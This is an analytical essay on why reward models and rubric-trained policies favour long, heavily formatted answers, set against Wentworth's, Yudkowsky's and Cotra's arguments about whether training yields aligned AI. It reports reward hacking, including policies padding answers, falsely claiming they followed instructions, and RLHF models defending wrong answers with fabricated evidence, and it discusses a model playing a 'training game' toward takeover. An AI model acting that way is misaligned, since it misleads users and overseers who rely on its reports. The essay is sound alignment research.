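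Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on medical and science questions with GRPO. Its answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more wrong ones. In the medical run with the more reliable checker, three leading models compared the trained policy with the starting model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. The researchers describe the link between these items and length as correlational.

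Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, changed the reward and so came closer to a causal test. They kept the rubric, which measures how much of the desired content an answer covers, and added a measure of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary for the rubric. The new reward is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low whenever either one is low. These are the results on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

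| Policy | Rubric coverage | Precision | Win rate against the starting model | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Trained on coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Trained on coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The lengths are probably in characters, because the training set-up allowed only 2,000 tokens. If so, the average answer from the policy trained on coverage was close to the limit and might have grown further without it. On science questions, answers grew less, from 2,673 to 4,453, and the policy won 38.6% of comparisons.

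Ryu and colleagues also tried adding two general items to each rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. Length fell only to 8,457. Two items among many barely change how much the reward rises with length, and a policy can fail both and still earn a higher reward by satisfying more of the others.

Length itself may not cause the damage, however. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a rubric-trained policy whose answers were 42% shorter gave no more appropriate answers than the longer-winded one. The paper describes length as the vehicle of the problem and attributes the problem itself to adding up separate items. It also tested a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy. At β = 0.04 the answers recovered their quality and length, but only because the policy had stopped learning and stayed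 close to the untrained model. The formula predicts this, since raising β shrinks the useful shifts along with the harmful ones.

Training can increase formatting in the same way. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a policy trained with one rubric-based reward opened 117 answers on two instruction-following tests with a bold line or a heading. On one of the tests, it stated in 228 of 1,200 answers that it had complied with the instructions. These additions broke the instructions, and the policy failed 63% of the capitalisation requirements. On the other test, accuracy rose by 12 points when the scoring also accepted answers that passed once the first line, the last line or the bold and italic markers were removed. A policy trained with a different rubric-based reward failed 34% of the capitalisation requirements and explicitly claimed compliance only once.

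Whether answers get longer or shorter during training depends on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about sound recordings and found that, without a length penalty, answers grew without limit under its rubric reward. With plain GRPO, where the reward depended on the final answer, length fell almost to zero because the policy learned to skip the reasoning and give only its conclusion.

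## Do surface features outcompete the quality concept?

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how AI systems might come to pursue what people intend without much special effort. A model pretrained on human text may already have a simple representation of human values, and training on noisy human feedback may reuse it. In a reward model, the reward head would likewise find the network's concept of a good answer and rely on it. Length and formatting biases look like evidence that this does not happen.

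### Reusing what pretraining learned

Wentworth points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but no single part of it represents a tree. In many networks trained only to predict, however, a single neuron or direction in the activations responds to trees. He explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest. The position of one molecule in the bark makes no difference on the other side of a field, so a network with limited capacity benefits from representing the tree and ignoring the molecule. He suggests that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, and that networks may therefore represent values simply too.

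Feedback then has to connect the system's behaviour to that representation. Human judgements are only a proxy for human values, and a learner with enough clean data would learn the proxy. But if the judgements are noisy, human values may fit them about as well as anything else. A learner that already has a model of values can score well by using it, and gains little from learning how people made the judgements.

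This works only if the data fall inside what Wentworth calls a window. They must be good enough to show that human values are a useful guide to the labels, but not good enough to show how the labelling process differs from those values. He warns that the window may not exist.

He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive networks end up with a simple representation of human values. If they do, he gave a 10–20% chance that feedback training produces an aligned system by reusing that representation. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, in line with his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. He put the long-term chance at perhaps half that. He thought the most likely failure was a system that developers had selected, by trial and error, for looking aligned.

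A review published with Wentworth's essay restates the idea in terms of learning theory. Labels are scarce, while unlabelled text is plentiful. If a concept has a short description in terms of what the network already knows, a learner needs few labels to find it, even if finding it from raw data would take a great many. Lovering and colleagues measured something similar by counting the bits needed to encode a feature's labels. So Wentworth's hope depends partly on how many bits it takes to specify quality to a reward head, compared with specifying length.

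Wentworth later clarified that he is confident that the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary across cultures far more than the idea of a tree does. He said most readers had missed this distinction. The concept of "a good answer" seems closer to a value than to one of these inputs.

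### The argument from length and formatting

The evidence on reward models suggests an argument against Wentworth's hope:

1. The network represents both surface features and something about quality.
2. Both kinds of feature fit the raters' choices.
3. Gradient descent favours features that are easy to use as well as features that predict the labels.
4. Surface features are easier to use than quality.
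5. The reward therefore rests partly on surface features.
6. The same will happen when the intended concept is human values.

Quality may not be a single concept. A good proof and a good condolence letter have little in common, and the best answer for a child may be a poor one for a specialist. A sceptical reader of Wentworth's essay made a similar complaint about "human values", saying that people use the phrase to cover contradictory things. If the network has no single representation of quality, surface features compete instead with many narrower features, such as correct arithmetic or an apt tone. This strengthens the argument that surface features win, because each narrow feature helps with only some prompts, whereas length can differ in almost every pair. The reward head would need many weights to assemble quality and only one for length.

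Preference labels themselves tend to favor longer answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, note that the chosen answer is the longer one 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from a chat model with the ratings they give. With the prompt, the model and the answer's position held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points per standard deviation, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. Length had the strongest association of any feature, although the survey of people's priorities hadn't asked about it. Text measures of the surveyed qualities and the features the survey left out together explained the ratings better than either set alone.

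A reward model trained on ratings that favour longer answers should favour them too, but only as much as the raters did. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured padding that people rejected, though those people had not labelled the training data. Wang and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to both the data and the learning process, which seems right. Surface cues do predict raters' choices, and training finds a solution that exploits those cues and may exaggerate them.

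In the worked example with two features, longer training removed length's early lead, but nonlinear networks may not recover as fully. Hermann and colleagues found a clear bias toward the shortcut when it was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, but they had amplified the shortcut 64-fold. In images, where the size of a coloured shape set its availability, a ratio of four was enough to produce a bias. Availability and predictivity are harder to separate in natural data. Lim and colleagues found that their measure of availability rose as a shortcut agreed more often with the true label, so a high value may partly reflect predictivity.

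Reweighting the training data can reduce a reward model's reliance on style. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on Gemma 2 9B with the Skywork preference data, then retrained it on the same pairs with different weights. To find which pairs promoted the bias, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained network. A pair promoted the bias if the copies that fitted it better tended to do worse on RM-Bench's hard questions, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. They then weighted the pairs so that retraining would make the model better on the hard questions and worse on the easy ones, where style favours the right answer. This raised accuracy on the hard questions by 14.2 points. A second version, with separate targets for each subject area, raised it by 10.2.

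**Do larger models make abstract concepts easier to use?** Among the RoBERTa models that Warstadt and colleagues trained or tested, only the one with the most pretraining began to prefer grammatical features to surface ones. But Wang and colleagues used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma to compute weights for preference pairs, and those weights also reduced the bias in the 2B and 27B versions. The same pairs evidently promote the bias at all three sizes, and the 27B model was still biased before the weights were applied.

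Christian and colleagues compared how probable each word was as a one-word answer under instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models. Llama favoured "Freedom" and Gemma favoured "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally widened as the models got larger. In the printed comparison of two small models, the token Gemma favoured most strongly over Llama was the double asterisk that opens bold text, ahead of "Love". Larger models may therefore start reward training with stronger biases, possibly including one towards formatting.

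A surface feature can outcompete quality by outweighing it when the two conflict, or by stopping the network from learning to use quality at all. The results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the reward depends on style. When each accuracy is converted to log-odds, half the gap between the easy and hard questions estimates what style contributes, and the average of the two values estimates what content contributes.

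| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 1.13 | 0.82 |
| Reweighted, one target per difficulty level | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Reweighted, separate targets by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 0.71 | 0.81 |

In the ordinary model, style contributes more to the score than content, so when they disagree, the model picks the answer style favors slightly more often than not. But when retraining reduced the effect of style by a third or more, the estimated effect of content did not rise. Accuracy on the normal questions, where both answers have the same style, barely changed either. If style had been keeping the network from learning about quality, both should have risen. Style seems to add to the score without displacing quality, at least in this model. Noisy labels, which reweighting does not correct,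 may be what limits the effect of content.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user, also suggests that they use content. When a language model reworded every answer without changing its meaning, the reward models' preferences largely stayed the same, and the paper concludes that those preferences rest on meaning. However, rewording need not change an answer's length or layout, and the benchmark's good and bad answers were already similar on the surface. The result shows that reward models can follow content when the answers differ little in style, which fits the table.

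The argument is weakest when extended from quality to values. Wang and colleagues call style bias a "litmus test" for alignment, arguing that developers who can't control trivial behaviour have little reason to expect to control what matters. But word count may be unusually easy for a reward model to use in place of quality, and honesty or kindness may have no substitute that is as easy to use. Still, some simple cues do accompany good values, as refusal phrases do harmlessness and agreement with the user does helpfulness. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference.

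Christian and colleagues come closest to testing this step, and their results support half of Wentworth's story. The networks already differed over "love" and "freedom" after pretraining alone, and reward models inherited the difference. It was still large after more than 630,000 preferences in reward models that others had trained with a method designed to preserve the original network's ability to write text. So reward training reuses what networks learned about values in pretraining. But the same labels produced different leanings in different networks. Love and freedom are both human values, and the networks may share the concepts and differ only in how much weight they give each one. If so, the labels have to determine those weights, just as they have to determine the weight on length.

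### Surface feature, quality concept or model of the raters

So far the contest has had two sides. Wentworth's window has a second edge, because a reward model could also learn to predict what raters will approve, mistakes included. Here is which answer each kind of reward would prefer:

| Choice | Length | Quality concept | Model of the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer or padded copy, with careful raters who dislike padding | Padded | Plain | Plain |
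| Plain answer or padded copy, with hurried raters who like padding | Padded | Plain | Padded |
| Correct answer or equally long error that persuades the raters | Neither | Correct | Error |

If hurried raters produced the labels, a reward model that favours longer answers may be following length itself or accurately reflecting the raters' preferences. Labels from careful raters separate these explanations. A reward model that favours padding those raters reject is following length and predicts their preferences poorly.

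*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue about Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, includes his argument that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects advanced systems to be lethal by default, argues that a better reward model makes this problem worse, because the best predictor of raters' choices must also predict their errors. A reward model that learns faithfully from feedback will give high scores to the cases that fool people, and a system that maximises those scores will look for more such cases.

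How easily the errors can be described affects Wentworth's window. Suppose a learner picks the predictor that minimizes the total bits needed to specify it and to encode the labels with its help. Specifying length takes 5 bits, quality 50, and a detailed model of the raters 500. These three figures are invented. As in the earlier example, length agrees with 65% of choices and quality with 80%, independently of each other. The detailed model predicts 85% of choices correctly.

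| Predictor | Bits per label | Total, 100 labels | Total, 1,000 labels | Total, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.93 | 98 | 939 | 9,346 |
| Quality | 0.72 | 122 | 772 | 7,269 |
| Quality and length | 0.68 | 123 | 734 | 6,850 |
| Detailed model of the raters | 0.61 | 561 | 1,110 | 6,598 |

Length alone needs the fewest total bits up to about 200 labels, quality and length together up to about 6,400, and the detailed model after that. Quality alone never needs the fewest, because the raters' error takes few bits to describe. Once there are enough labels to justify specifying quality, there are also enough to justify 5 more bits for length, which explains some of the choices that quality doesn't. If the raters' errors were random, neither length nor any model of the raters could improve on quality, and quality alone would continue to need the fewest bits however many labels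 were added.

Gradient descent does not minimise this total exactly, and it can blend predictors instead of choosing one. Still, the calculation shows that a quality concept plus a small weight on length is already a crude model of the raters. The part of a reward model's length bias that matches the raters' own taste is an instance of Yudkowsky's problem, and only the excess is evidence that gradient descent favours surface features.

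The two speakers in the dialogue disagree about how much rater error matters. One sees no reason why a reward that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The other answers that in some situations ratings are far from what people want. For example, visitors to a theme park might spend 95% of their time in queues that make up 30% of their memories, and people badly underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness. An approximate reward would be acceptable if it were roughly right everywhere, but strong optimisation finds the places where it is badly wrong.

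Wentworth hopes that a system will both organise its thinking around a human-like concept of happiness and have that concept as its target. The more pessimistic speaker also argues that the first could happen without the second. This speaker expects the concept to form but thinks training will make the rating process the target, because pursuing high ratings earns more reward whenever the two targets differ. The doubter replies that a system early in training has no clear picture of the rating process, so simple rules such as not hurting people might take hold first and survive.

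Length bias is some evidence for the skeptical view, because reward models seem to learn simple features early. But length is morally neutral, and the experiments don't suggest that good rules are easier to use than bad ones.

Evidence that raters' errors shape trained models comes from experiments cited by Lamparth and colleagues. In these experiments, models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with fabricated or selectively chosen evidence, and human approval rose while correctness barely changed. A policy could do this with answers of any length, so removing length bias from a reward would not prevent it.

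### Cotra's test

Ajeya Cotra's *Appendices* (2022), published on the blog Cold Takes, accompany an essay arguing that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably ends with AI systems taking control. She expects a capable model trained on human feedback to play what she calls the training game, meaning that it behaves well when people can check and exploits their mistakes when they can't. She also describes the kind of evidence that would change her mind:

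1. Show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red.
2. Describe a training procedure that should reward the model for using it, such as a reward for approaching red objects.
3. Predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects.
4. Show that the prediction was right.

She wants many such results across different fields. They would make her less worried because they would show that researchers understand a specific way gradient descent falls short of maximising reward. A model that predictably misses available reward is less likely to find every reward that comes from deceiving people.

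It is unclear whether length bias is a case of an easy feature, word count, outcompeting a concept of quality that the network already has. There is evidence that instruction-tuned networks represent truthfulness and safety, but nobody has established that a pretrained network can recognise good answers in general. Raters also lean towards longer answers, so a reward model that uses length is partly doing what it was trained to do. And researchers proposed the easy-features explanation only after they had noticed length bias.

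Experiments designed to test the explanation do somewhat better. The BERT model that Lovering and colleagues discuss relied on word overlap even though it represented who did what to whom. This example meets the first condition and most of the second, but the researchers were explaining a known failure. Their own experiments measured description length separately and related it to the amount of counter-evidence each model needed, which is close to a prediction. The GPT-2 task that required counting spaces fails the first condition because the network could barely do it.

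Cotra also doubts how much experiments on small models can show. She compares them to aliens experimenting on mice to learn whether arriving humans will conquer them. The models she discussed in 2022 lacked the awareness of their situation that the training game requires, and BERT and GPT-2 are older and smaller.

So length bias is weak evidence by her standard. If gradient descent reliably settles for easily learned features, that casts doubt on both Wentworth's hope and the prediction that a model will learn exactly what its raters will let through. Neither conclusion is safe, because a reward model can rely on such features when labels are few or the network is weak and later become a good model of the raters, as the invented figures in the table illustrate.

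### The optimists' case

Optimists can point out that researchers could find these biases by counting words and asterisks, without examining a network's internals. They saw answers getting longer, measured the effect, and have since reduced it. Wang and colleagues describe reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million, with the best results so far on RM-Bench in resisting length and formatting bias. Some models now penalise length too much, but developers can measure and correct that error too.

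A second argument is that training reinforces the behaviour it rewards, so developers would need to stop rewarding behaviour they don't want. Pessimists often compare training with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and produced creatures that like ice cream. But evolution shaped only the learning process that people are born with, while gradient descent adjusts the trained network directly. Eating ice cream also triggers the brain's reward circuits, so it is no surprise that people like it. Singhal and colleagues' experiments fit this argument, since answers grew longer under rewards that rose with length but not under a reward that fell with it.

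Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to attach their desires to, whereas a language model has read millions of examples of people discussing and acting on their values. Optimists expect this abundance of data to make human values an easier target than most. They add that a system can predict something well without wanting anything. An accurate model of raters is a scoring function, and nothing about it implies a plan to manipulate them.

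Each of these arguments has a limit. Developers could correct length bias because they had an independent standard, such as maths answers known to be right. The reweighting method works for any bias that a benchmark can measure, but a benchmark can't reveal a bias when people make the same mistake in it as in the training labels. Corrections can also cause new problems. In the first version of the reweighting, accuracy collapsed on sensitive questions that a model should answer, and Lamparth and colleagues warn that removing one bias can shift training towards another, correlated one. Wang and colleagues traced the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause, which supports the more optimistic view.

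The advice not to reward unwanted behaviour assumes that raters recognise it. A scoring function can cause harm without a plan to do so. If persuasive errors score well, training makes them more common, just as it does with long answers.

One of the other hopes Cotra answers is that varied data would make raters' errors cancel out. For example, an agent that learned to fetch a yellow gem might go for anything yellow, but training it on gems of many colours would teach it to look for the shape. She accepts that variety helps, but says that some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. The evidence on length supports her. The open datasets come from different people and tasks, yet the chosen answer tends to be longer in all of them, so pooling them would not cancel the preference.

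Cotra grants that if honesty is easier to learn than deception, this might decide which one a model learns when both earn nearly equal rewards, but she expects raters' blind spots to make the difference in reward large. Length bias suggests that ease of use can matter even when another feature is a better predictor, which is more than she allows. But it gives no reason to think that honesty is easier to learn, and it is probably harder for a reward model to judge whether a claim is true than whether it sounds confident.

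Some optimists point instead to how often gradient descent has done better than theory predicted. Networks with far more parameters than training examples generalise well, and language models handle tasks that nobody trained them on. Cotra replies that these successes show networks doing what earns a high reward, or would have earned one, in new situations. When the reward contains a mistake, generalising well means repeating it in more situations. The policies Park and colleagues trained did this with length.
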